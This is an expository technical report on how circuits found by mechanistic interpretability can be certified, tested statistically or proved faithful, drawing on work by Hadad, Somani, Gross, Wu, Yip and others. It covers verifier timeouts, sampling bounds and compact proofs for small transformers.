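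The best verifier can run out of time even on much smaller classifiers. For one set of queries, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six classifiers trained to be easy to certify, with 10,000 queries per classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It timed out on 5% of all the queries, and on 14% of those for the worst classifier.

Even the way a function is written can matter. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove. For example, if a unit's sum z always lies between 1 and 3, the unit is stable and outputs z. But z also equals 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z), which uses two unstable units. (The example is made up here, and the tool's own method may differ.)

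A verifier's proof is also only as reliable as the verifier. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, in some cases because a counterexample was missing or invalid. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. The organisers don't usually know the right answer in advance, so they may not notice a false proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. The competition therefore includes 100 networks built, much like those in the hardness proof, from 3-SAT formulas whose answers are known. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, but such proofs can't always be short unless NP equals coNP.

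The 2026 version of the competition's file format lets researchers refer to several networks in one query, so they can compare a network with its circuit without first merging the two by hand.

### Certified circuits in image networks

Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to certify circuits in four small networks. One recognises handwritten digits (MNIST) and has two hidden layers, with 13 and 11 ReLUs. The other three are convolutional. One sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), another recognises German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the third predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from images of the runway (TaxiNet).

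For each network, the experiment used at least 100 batches of three test images. In the classification tasks, the three images in each batch came from the same class. The experiment searched for circuits separately for each batch, using two versions of greedy removal that set removed components to 0. The sampling version removed a component if the remaining circuit stayed within the tolerance on the three images. The certified version removed it only if α,β-CROWN proved that the remaining circuit stayed within the tolerance throughout a small ball around each image. The verifier then checked whether the circuits from the sampling version also stayed within the tolerance throughout these balls.

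| Network | Components | Radius of balls | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold | Average size, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

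The sampling version took less than a third of a second on average, so certification was thousands of times slower. All the certified circuits necessarily hold, because the method never drops a component without a proof. Their size is more informative, since they are only 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones. They can still be large, as in TaxiNet, where they leave out only about one filter in eight.

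Certification took about 20 seconds per component for MNIST and GTSRB and 41 seconds for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 45 seconds of branching per query. Greedy removal keeps a component when time runs out, so some CIFAR-10 circuits may contain filters that a longer run would have removed.

The balls are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital image are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. On that scale, the MNIST balls allow each pixel to change by two levels and the CIFAR-10 balls by three. The GTSRB balls don't reach the next level, so the only ordinary digital image in each ball is the one at its centre. Yet 72% of the sampled GTSRB circuits failed somewhere in these balls. Greedy removal makes such failures likely, because it tends to drop components until the error on the three images is close to the tolerance. (This comparison is derived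 here.)

On MNIST, the certified circuits contain nearly all the neurons in the sampled ones. With a radius of 0.005, they have an average of 2.6 extra neurons and lack only 0.7 neurons that the sampled circuits have. In a CIFAR-10 example, a photograph of a bird, the certified circuit has four first-layer filters and the sampled circuit has three of them. When Hadad and colleagues perturbed the photograph, much of the change was in the lower part of the image. Of the four filters, only the extra one had strong positive activations there. This may be why the certified circuit needs it, but they present the example only as an illustration.

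A second experiment tested patching-robustness, in which the patches vary instead of the circuit's input. The patches came from inputs in larger balls than before. The table compares circuits certified for all these patches with circuits found by zero-patching and mean-patching.

| Network | Zero-patched circuits that hold | Mean-patched circuits that hold | Average size: zero, mean, certified | Time to certify |
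|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 | 176 s |

On MNIST the certified circuits are the smallest of the three kinds. This is possible because the patches differ, and setting a unit to 0 may disturb the output more than giving it a value from a similar image. The CIFAR-10 circuits keep about 65 of the 72 filters, which leaves few to patch.

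The percentages exclude batches on which the verifier timed out. Timeouts made up 5% or less of batches in the first experiment, but 31% for CIFAR-10 in the second. Over all the CIFAR-10 batches, the share of zero-patched circuits that hold could therefore be from about 32% to 63%.

Hadad and colleagues also examined how close greedy removal comes to finding the smallest faithful circuit, using 50 individual MNIST images. They used blocking sets of up to three neurons to compute a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs the greedy circuit matched this bound, so if the faithfulness test is monotonic, no smaller circuit would have passed the test.

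### A transformer altered so that a solver can check it

Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the input. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations by their standard deviation, adds division and square roots. The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation.

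Somani, an independent researcher who published his work as a preprint, started with a language model of about 8,000 parameters. It has to close a quotation with the right mark in one task and a bracket with the right bracket in the other, and each task has exactly 128 possible inputs. A solver verified a circuit with three connections for the first task and one with six for the second. It proved that

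- each circuit makes the same choice as a short symbolic program
- changes that are irrelevant to the task don't affect the choice
- deleting any connection changes the choice on at least one input
- the choice survives small changes to the activations just before the output.

The last proof was fragile. When Somani trained the same design again, the verifier found no wrong choices but returned "unknown" for half of the inputs in each task. The model used a piecewise linear form of normalisation, and the small changes could move it from one linear piece to another. The verifier followed only one piece instead of splitting into cases. After he removed the normalisation and retrained the model, all the proofs succeeded.

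For a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, encoding the attention layers directly produced formulas that were too hard for the solver. Somani therefore changed the model in several ways:

1. He replaced softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative that often gives weights of exactly 0.
2. He replaced the smooth activation function with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of setting them to 0.
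3. He replaced all 25 normalisation steps with fixed linear maps, during a further 5,000 steps of training.
4. In the circuit for closing quotations, he replaced the attention head's rule for choosing positions with a short program that depends only on the tokens and their positions.

The first three changes made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its loss from 3.134 to 3.206. Removing the normalisation accounts for 0.009 of that increase.

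The fourth caused more trouble. Retraining the whole model restored the right answers, but the model no longer depended on the programs, since removing them all did not change its choices. To prevent this, Somani trained only the weights that carry values into and out of the program heads and froze the rest. The resulting circuit runs from the token embeddings through the first feedforward layer and one program head to the scores of the two quotation marks.

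The solver verified all four properties for this three-connection circuit on a list of 1,280 prompts. This took 67 seconds in total and required no search. Once the prompt is fixed, the program head selects fixed positions and every LeakyReLU unit has a known state, so the circuit reduces to a single calculation in exact fractions.

The robustness property also reduces to a formula. The gap between the two marks' scores is a linear function of the final activations. If each activation changes by at most ε, the gap changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the gap is 3 and the absolute weights sum to 200, the choice can't change as long as ε is below 0.015. For the real circuit, this limit on ε varied by prompt, and the smallest was also about 0.015.

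Ordinary runs on the 1,280 prompts are enough to check the circuit's choices and whether irrelevant changes matter. Another 3,840 runs, with one connection deleted at a time, show that each connection matters. Somani counts the evidence about connections and irrelevant changes among the benefits of his framework, but apart from rounding errors, only the robustness property cannot be checked by enumeration alone.

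The proofs also don't show that the model relies on this circuit, even though the verified circuit can do the task. Before any programs were installed, deleting the two attention heads first selected for replacement left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct. The model therefore already had another way to get nearly all the answers, and it can mostly do the task without the program head.

Somani fitted a small ReLU network to the behaviour of an existing circuit for closing quotations, then searched for a short program with the same behaviour. The program agreed with every example used to select it, but a solver found an input on which it failed. Given a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one.

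### Why the bracket circuit kept all 144 heads

Before building the quotation circuit, Somani tried to find exact circuits by removing parts of the model. He selected each circuit on one set of prompts and then tested it once on new prompts. For brackets, a circuit selected on 256 prompts was right on 247 of 256 new ones. The next, selected on 512 prompts, was right on 255 of 256. The third, selected on 768 prompts with a stricter rule, was right on all 512 new prompts, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads in the model.

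The task itself doesn't explain the difference, since closing a bracket and closing a quotation both require the model to find the opening symbol and copy its type. The third attempt at a quotation circuit kept only 17 connections, though it failed on one of the 512 new prompts. Somani concludes that the model spreads the two behaviours over its parts differently, which is plausible but describes the result without explaining it. His search also doesn't prove that an exact bracket circuit needs 144 heads, since a different removal order or patching scheme might have found a smaller one.

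### Smaller domains, claims and networks

On MNIST, larger domains led to larger certified circuits. When the radius of the balls increased from 0.005 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 neurons, and the average time rose from 677 to 1,700 seconds. Hadad and colleagues count 31 neurons in the network, although its layer sizes add up to 34. On either count, the circuits for the larger balls contain most of the network, so they explain little. Some of the extra neurons may be there only because the verifier ran out of time.

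Weakening the claim has a similar effect. With a radius of 0.01, a circuit that keeps the correct class's score within 2 has 15.8 neurons on average. The average falls to 12.0 if the circuit only has to keep the winning class ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, and rises to 28.1 if it has to keep all ten scores within 4. A certified circuit's size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the verifier proved.

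Hadad and colleagues used unaltered networks and continuous ranges of inputs, which limited them to networks with at most 72 components. Somani handled a much larger model, but he altered it, compared only two possible answers and listed the prompts in advance. His perturbations also enter after the last non-linear layer, so no unit is unstable, and the verification time grows in proportion to the number of prompts instead of exponentially with the number of units. After the initial set-up, each of the 1,280 prompts takes about 0.04 seconds. At that speed, checking every string of ten tokens from the small model's vocabulary would take more than a million years.

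## What testing on samples can establish

Running the circuit and the network on random inputs gives an estimate of how often a hypothesis fails on inputs from a particular distribution. This is much easier than verifying that no input in a domain refutes the hypothesis, and it is feasible even for networks far too large to verify.

### The rule of three

Fix a circuit, a patching scheme, a tolerance δ and a distribution of inputs. Let p be the failure rate, meaning the probability that the circuit's error exceeds δ on an input from this distribution. If a researcher draws N inputs independently, the chance that all of them pass is

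(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ e^(−pN).

The chance that all N inputs pass is below 5% once pN exceeds 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So if they all pass, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is at most about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand tests without a failure give a bound of 0.3%. The 95% describes the method, in that if the true failure rate were above the bound, all N inputs would pass less than one time in twenty.

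The formula depends only on the number of passes and failures, not on the size of the network. Each test takes longer on a larger network, but the researcher doesn't need more tests.

The method still gives a bound when a few tests fail. With one failure in N tests, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/N. Somani's bracket circuit with all 144 attention heads was right on all 512 new prompts, so its failure rate is at most 0.6% with 95% confidence, assuming the prompts were independent draws. His 17-connection quotation circuit failed once in 512, which gives a bound of 0.9%, so on this evidence the much smaller circuit is nearly as good.

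The researcher has to choose the circuit before drawing the test inputs. If a search picks the circuit because it passes on those inputs, the passes are weaker evidence. With M possible circuits, adding up the chances that each one passes by luck gives a corrected bound, derived here, of (3 + ln M)/N. A network with 31 components has 2³¹ possible circuits, so the bound is about 24.5/N, or 2.5% for a thousand inputs. The sampled circuits of Hadad and colleagues came from only three images each. Even for a circuit chosen in advance, three passes allow a failure rate of up to 63%, so it's not very surprising that only 9.5% to 46.5% of those circuits held throughout small balls.

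### A failure too rare to find by sampling

The network G, which hides a 3-SAT formula behind one unit, shows that finding no errors in a sample may be weak evidence about the worst case. (The calculations for G are this report's own.) If the formula has 20 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, the circuit h is wrong on at most 1/20! of the box, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

The circuit can err only where the coordinates' distances from the satisfying corner add up to at most 1. The share of the box where this holds is 1/20!, which can be derived by ordering random numbers. Twenty random numbers between 0 and 1 can come in 20! different orders, all equally likely, so the lists in increasing order fill 1/20! of the box. Replacing each number after the first by its gap from the one before preserves volume and turns the increasing lists into exactly the lists of non-negative numbers with a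 sum of at most 1. If δ is ½ instead of 0, the distances have to add up to less than ½, and the share falls to at most 4 × 10⁻²⁵.

At a billion random tests per second, finding the first failure with δ = 0 would take at least 77 years on average. Sampling only corners would be far faster, since one corner in 2²⁰ (about a million) is a failure. With so few corners, a researcher could also test them all. With 300 variables, neither approach would work.

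After a thousand random tests without a failure, the researcher uses the rule of three to conclude, correctly, that h fails on at most 0.3% of the box. But the hardness proof depends on whether the failure rate is exactly 0, which no number of random tests without a failure can establish. The rule also limits only how often the error exceeds δ, not how large the error is.

### Other distributions and chosen inputs

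The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples. In the first toy network, for example, the circuit made of unit A alone passes every test for x between −1 and 1. If the inputs in use are distributed uniformly from −1 to 2, the circuit's error exceeds 0.1 on 30% of them.

If the input distribution shifts but no set of inputs becomes more than c times as likely as before, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/N to 3c/N. For language models, people rarely know c. Prompts made from a template cause a related problem, because a thousand prompts that differ only in the names may be closer to one independent test than to a thousand.

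If someone chooses inputs to cause a failure, the failure rate hardly matters, because one bad input is enough. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) note in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that networks that do well on large test sets can still react wrongly to slight changes in their inputs. In G, the error is exactly 0 around a typical point, so an attacker who did not build G and sees only the error cannot tell which direction leads to a failure.

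### Counting the inputs that fail

Some people may want the exact number of violating inputs rather than an estimate. For inputs on a finite grid, such as all numbers with three decimal places, Marzari and colleagues prove that this counting problem is complete for #P (read "sharp P"), the class of problems that involve counting the certificates for an instance of an NP problem. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because knowing whether the count is above 0 answers the yes/no question. It can also be much harder. For example, when clauses have two literals instead of three, a program can decide satisfiability in polynomial time, but counting the satisfying assignments is #P-complete.

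Their proof uses the original reduction by Katz and colleagues and assumes that every input is 0 or 1. Each satisfying assignment then corresponds to exactly one violating input. They suggest extending the proof to finer grids, but there the original gadgets would also count inputs such as the one where every coordinate is ½. G avoids this problem. Its error reaches 1 only at satisfying corners, so the number of inputs with an error of 1 is the number of satisfying assignments, even if the box contains all real numbers. (This variant is derived here.)

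Estimating the share of violating inputs is easy if a fixed additive error is acceptable. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 independent samples are enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, again regardless of the network's size. Estimating the share to within a constant factor is NP-hard, for the same reason as estimating a network's maximum output that closely.

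Marzari and colleagues built an exact counter on top of a verifier. It checks whether a region contains any violating input and whether it contains any safe one, and splits the region in two if it contains both. The counter took three to four hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. With five inputs, it didn't finish in 24 hours.

They also offer a randomised method, CountingProVe, which repeatedly cuts the region so that the violations found by sampling are split evenly, keeps one side at random, and counts exactly once the region is small enough. On the networks with five inputs it took about two hours and gave intervals 3.6 to 4.8 percentage points wide, with 99% confidence. Plain sampling looks better for this purpose. CountingProVe draws 1.5 million samples for a single cut, and the same number of samples from the whole region would give the share to within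 about 0.13 percentage points at the same confidence. (This comparison is derived here.)

Neither method can replace a proof. On one of the collision-avoidance networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that no input violates a certain property, while CountingProVe ran for about four hours and put the share of violating inputs between 0% and 2.54%. On another network, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 8 seconds, and CountingProVe returned a range of 2.35% to 5.22%. The estimate is useful in this second case because one counterexample doesn't show how common violations are.

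### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six circuits from the literature. Two came from transformers compiled from a known program, so the right circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in GPT-2 small and in even smaller transformers. The strictest tests ask three things:

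- Equivalence: do the circuit and the model each score better than the other about half the time?
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, is the performance of what remains statistically unrelated to the model's?
- Minimality: does removing any connection matter more than removing a random connection that someone has just added?

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
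| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence ("induction") | fail | pass | pass |
| Next variable name in Python documentation | fail | fail | unclear |
| Who receives the object in a sentence | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year than the one given | fail | fail | fail |

(The "unclear" entry is a pass in the main results and a failure in the appendix.)

The equivalence test measures how often a circuit outscores the model, not how far apart their scores are, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. The induction circuit failed because it beat the model on only 3% of inputs. A circuit that always scored a millionth lower than the model would also fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. In addition, a circuit passes the first two tests when the data don't show a difference, so a small dataset makes passing easier. The induction dataset has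 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real difference.

They also found that the two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so the circuits are clearly not arbitrary. But they are not minimal, because about half of the connections in the circuit for years, and a fifth of those in the circuit for recipients, could be removed with little loss.

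All of these tests check only outputs or scores. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) also test the intermediate steps. They require each step of the proposed algorithm to match the corresponding part of the network with probability at least 1 − ε. They also replace parts of the network with the proposed steps and require the final answer to stay the same with at least that probability.

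Their main example is a small transformer that decides whether a formula with ten two-literal clauses and up to five variables is satisfiable. In their explanation, the first block reads the formula into a list of clauses, and 34 neurons in the second block then respond to particular assignments that satisfy it. The first step matched on all 80,000 test formulas, which gave ε = 0.0000374. This follows the rule of three, which gives 3/80,000 = 0.0000375.

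The second step shows why examining the network's internals matters. Palumbo and colleagues describe the 34 neurons both with decision trees and with simpler rules of the form "fires if any of these assignments works".

| Description of the neurons | Internal state differs | Final answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | up to 18.2% | up to 1.28% |
| Simpler rules | up to 30.9% | up to 0.29% |

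A researcher who checked only the final answers would prefer the simpler rules, although they describe the neurons less accurately.

They also confirmed an earlier explanation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, with no mismatches and ε = 0.000335. But this result depends on what counts as a match, since ε was 1 when they instead compared the second step's values rounded to one decimal place. The model has only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, so running all of them would give exact failure rates without any statistics.

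### Circuits that the tests can't tell apart

Several circuits may pass the same tests. A made-up network with two inputs and four ReLUs computes the average of

p = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) and
q = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and answers "yes" if the result is above ¼. When the inputs are 0 or 1, p and q both equal 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. So the two units behind p and the two behind q are separate circuits, and with the other pair set to 0, each gives the network's answer on all four inputs. No test on those inputs can favour one over the other.

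Testing more inputs helps a little. On (½, ½), the network and the q circuit answer "yes" and the p circuit answers "no". But on (0.4, 0), the network answers "yes" and both circuits answer "no", so the q circuit isn't right everywhere either. More generally, Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that circuits and algorithms are related many-to-many, so finding a circuit doesn't settle which algorithm the network uses.

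### Stability under changes to the dataset

A slightly different dataset might also have led to a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* addresses this by running any circuit-finding algorithm on many random subsets of the dataset. The default for images is 1,000 runs, and in each run every example has a 0.6 probability of being deleted. A component is "in" if we can be confident that more than 95% of such runs would include it, and "out" if we can be confident that more than 95% would exclude it. Otherwise it is undecided and left out of the final circuit.

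Adding, deleting or replacing one example can affect a run only if the run keeps that example, which happens 40% of the time. A component with 95% of the votes therefore still has at least 55%, a majority. Two edits could affect 64% of the runs, so the default setting protects against only one edit.

An algorithm that ignored its dataset and always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable, however unfaithful that circuit was. G gives a less artificial case, derived here. Suppose the algorithm keeps the hidden unit t only if t matters on some example, and the dataset contains no example where it does. Every run then excludes t. Even if someone adds the satisfying corner to the dataset, 60% of the runs delete it again and still exclude t. (Strictly, t is now undecided, because 60% is below the threshold, whereas the printed theorem states that its status can't change. The argument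 protects only the majority vote.)

The accuracy figures in *Certified Circuits* also measure how often a circuit is right, not how faithfully it reproduces the network. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network 7%. A circuit that is right where the network is wrong doesn't reproduce what the network does. The test is easy to score well on, because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%.

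## Using the explanation to shorten the proof

A branch-and-bound verifier works from a network's weights and a sampling test from its outputs, and neither uses what a researcher has learned about how the network computes its answers. If an explanation is right, the network treats many inputs alike for a known reason, and a proof could cover them together instead of one at a time. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote such proofs for very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, and judged an explanation by how short a proof it allowed and how strong a guarantee the proof gave.

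### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random seeds, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention layer with a single head, and no ReLU layers. The head gives the four numbers weights that add up to 1, then takes the weighted average of what it reads from them. A direct path also carries the last number to the output.

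The weight grows about 3.4-fold each time a number goes up by 1, and the head copies whatever it reads. On (12, 40, 63, 5), practically all the weight therefore goes to 63, and the network outputs 63. The explanation also suggests where mistakes are likely. On (62, 62, 62, 63), the 63 gets only 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the weight. (This second example is derived here.)

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 programs that compute a lower bound on accuracy from a network's weights, and gave a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for every network of this design. The record of a program's run on one network is therefore a proof of the bound for that network, and the number of operations in the run measures the proof's length.

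The brute-force program runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. It needs no explanation and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, at an estimated cost of 2⁴⁷ operations. (A rough count made here, with about 2¹⁶ operations per run, gives closer to 2⁴⁰. The other programs are still far cheaper.)

The cubic program relies on attention taking a weighted average. On (10, 63, 25, 7), the 10 and the 25 are distractors. If the network is right whenever only one of them appears alongside 63 and 7, it is also right when both do. So it's enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The program also assumes the worst ordering of each input. The number of cases stays around 64³ even for longer lists, whereas brute force on lists of ten numbers would take 64¹⁰ runs. The cubic program needs about 2²⁵ operations and proves an accuracy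 of 95.3%.

The other 100 programs are sub-cubic, so they can't go through all combinations of three numbers and must use more of the explanation. For example, if the largest number is 50, a distractor of 45 or less gets at most 1/480 of the weight that 50 gets. The program can therefore treat all such distractors as one case and assume that the head copies the most harmful of them. The best of these programs needs about 2²¹ operations and proves a bound of 70.2%.

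| Program | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, approximating the direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The last guarantee covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the direct path hardly affects the networks' answers.

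### Unexplained parts at their worst

A proof has to allow for the most harmful values that the parts outside a circuit could take, whereas patching gives those parts fixed values. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". If the network's answer is right even with the most harmful values, it is right whatever the unexplained parts do. A wrong explanation can therefore make the guarantee weak, but not false.

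Finding the worst value of each part separately saves time, but it can combine values that never occur together. In a made-up example, an output is f + g, and both depend on the same number y. When y = 0, f is 10 and g is within 1 of 0. When y = 1, f is 0 and g is within 1 of 10. The sum is always at least 9, but adding the separate minimums gives −1. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average of g for each y into f. If those averages are 0 and 10, f becomes 10 in both cases, what remains of g is at least −1, and the bound is 9. Without this step, their best sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

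They also estimate how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour, given its assumed structure. Brute force leaves 2³⁰, one for each of the 64 output scores on each of the 64⁴ inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the sub-cubic proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³. Shorter proofs therefore tend to come with more understanding, although their guarantees are weaker.

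Part of that weakness comes from explanations that are only approximately true. The table of attention scores is nearly "rank one", which here means that a score depends almost entirely on the number being read rather than the last number. Among the 151 networks, those that fit this description better tended to get better guarantees from the same kind of proof. The relationship was loose, and even for the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

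### Small errors without structure

The score table is a product of four matrices. Replacing the whole table with a rank-one approximation leaves a small error. Replacing each of the four matrices with a rank-one approximation would take less computation, and each of those errors is also small. But the worst-case combined error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee vacuous. The only way Gross and colleagues found to rule out this worst case was to multiply out the matrices, which the shorter proof was meant to avoid.

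The worst case is so pessimistic because it assumes that errors never cancel. If 1,000 errors are each 0.01 in size and have random signs, their total is typically around 0.3, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total of 10. In a deep network, later layers can magnify this excess.

Gross and colleagues call such leftovers structureless noise and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they stay small. A researcher may understand all of a network's structure and still be unable to give a short proof that nothing else matters. The network G is the extreme case, because there may be no short proof that its unit t never matters, even when that is true.

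### What a claim about every input would need

The guarantees for these transformers concern average accuracy over a finite set of inputs. A network with 99.92% accuracy still gets about 13,000 of those inputs wrong, so no method could prove that it is right on every input.

Several changes, derived here, would turn this approach into a proof of faithfulness as defined for circuits. The program would have to compare the network's output with the circuit's instead of with the right answer, and check that they differ by at most δ. It would also have to certify every case in the domain, because any uncertified case could contain a counterexample. If the inputs are real numbers, each case has to be a region, and the program can no longer fall back on brute force. In a network with ReLU layers, the bound for each region also has to hold for every activation pattern that occurs there.

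The cubic program certifies its cases one by one, so the existing programs can support a narrower universal claim, that the network is right on *every* input that passes. This claim would be most useful if those inputs had a simple description, such as "the largest number is at least 5 above the others".

### Proofs for networks with ReLUs

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The network takes two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

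Their proof compares the trained network with an idealised version built from the explanation. In the idealised network, an answer's score depends only on how that answer differs from the right one. The right answer therefore leads by the same margin on every input, and running the network once is enough to find that margin. For each input, the program then computes the most that differences between the trained and idealised scores could narrow the margin. If this is less than the margin, the trained network must also be right. For example, if the margin is 10 and the differences could narrow it by at most 7, the right answer still leads by at least 3.

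This resembles a faithfulness check, with the idealised network in place of the circuit, except that any difference is allowed as long as the answer stays correct.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, taking 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The speedup is modest because there are few inputs, but it should increase for larger groups. With N rearrangements, the running time grows like N² instead of N³.

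The guarantees were close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks at 0% didn't have the structure that the explanation describes. For example, some lacked units that the idealised network needs. Trying to write a proof uncovered gaps that other tests could have missed.

An earlier explanation of the same networks gave a guarantee of 0% every time. Its supporters had tested it by changing values inside the networks, but Wu and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they made the same changes in a network for which the explanation can't be right. They don't treat the 0% guarantee as strong evidence against the explanation either, because the explanation correctly describes some of the structure and their translation of it into a proof may have made the guarantee lower than necessary.

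*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains a ReLU layer in transformers that add two numbers a and b modulo 59. (Sums wrap round after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11.) Attention is constant in these transformers, so the ReLU layer is the only non-linear part. Earlier work had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its 512 ReLUs convert one into the other.

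For each answer c, the layer approximates the integral

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and k is one of a few frequencies. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each ReLU has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in a textbook approximation of an integral.

This lets us bound the error for all inputs at once. The main part of the curve never has a slope steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so the widths and positions of the rectangles limit how far the total area can be from the integral. The calculation takes one step per ReLU, without going through the 3,481 input pairs.

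For the four frequencies in the main example, the proved error bound is between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size. The actual error, found by brute force, is 3% to 5%. Most of the gap arises because the proof can't account for errors that cancel out, such as when one rectangle is too large and its neighbour too small. The result is a universal claim about only one layer, and it doesn't by itself show that the final answer is right.

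### Attempts to automate the proofs

All these proofs were tailored by hand to one task. *Evaluating Explanations*, a framework from 2025, recommends such proofs for testing any mechanistic explanation, because they measure both accuracy and simplicity. Testing explanations this way won't be practical for large models unless a program can write most of the proof.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe based on crosscoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to describe the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. The proof goes through the layers in order. If a layer can magnify errors by a factor of K, then

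error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error.

Suppose, for illustration, that K = 3 and each layer adds a new error of 0.1. The bound then reaches 4 after four layers. The resulting guarantee is vacuous for the full model, but not within a single feedforward layer.

Much of the new error comes from several features affecting the same ReLU at once. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for this overlap, on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. When they kept only the strongest feature at each ReLU in one layer, the penalised crosscoder retained 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. The penalty makes the explanation easier to use in a proof, but stronger penalties make it a less accurate description of the model.

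Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also changed the explanation to make it easier to verify. They study networks trained to imitate a layer of a language model using features that people can label. For GPT-2, they proved upper bounds on the difference between the layer and its imitation, over a region around the activations that reworded sentences produce. The bounds increase in later layers, but so do the errors that an attack finds, so the verifier isn't the only cause. Using the verifier during training reduced the bound for one imitation by about 90%.

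Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when the wording changed. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of sentences when they replaced one word with a synonym. Their guarantees also cover each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

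### Arguments that are not proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that structureless noise may require weaker guarantees, which cover typical cases rather than worst cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has been developing this alternative under the name "heuristic arguments". In Filan (2023), Mark Xu of ARC discusses the approach and *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a paper on how to make heuristic mathematical reasoning precise.

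The presumption of independence means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. For the 1,000 errors of size 0.01, a heuristic argument with random signs gives an estimated total of around 0.3. If most of the errors turned out to have the same sign, the estimate would go up. A heuristic estimate can therefore change as people learn more, unlike a proof, which stays valid.

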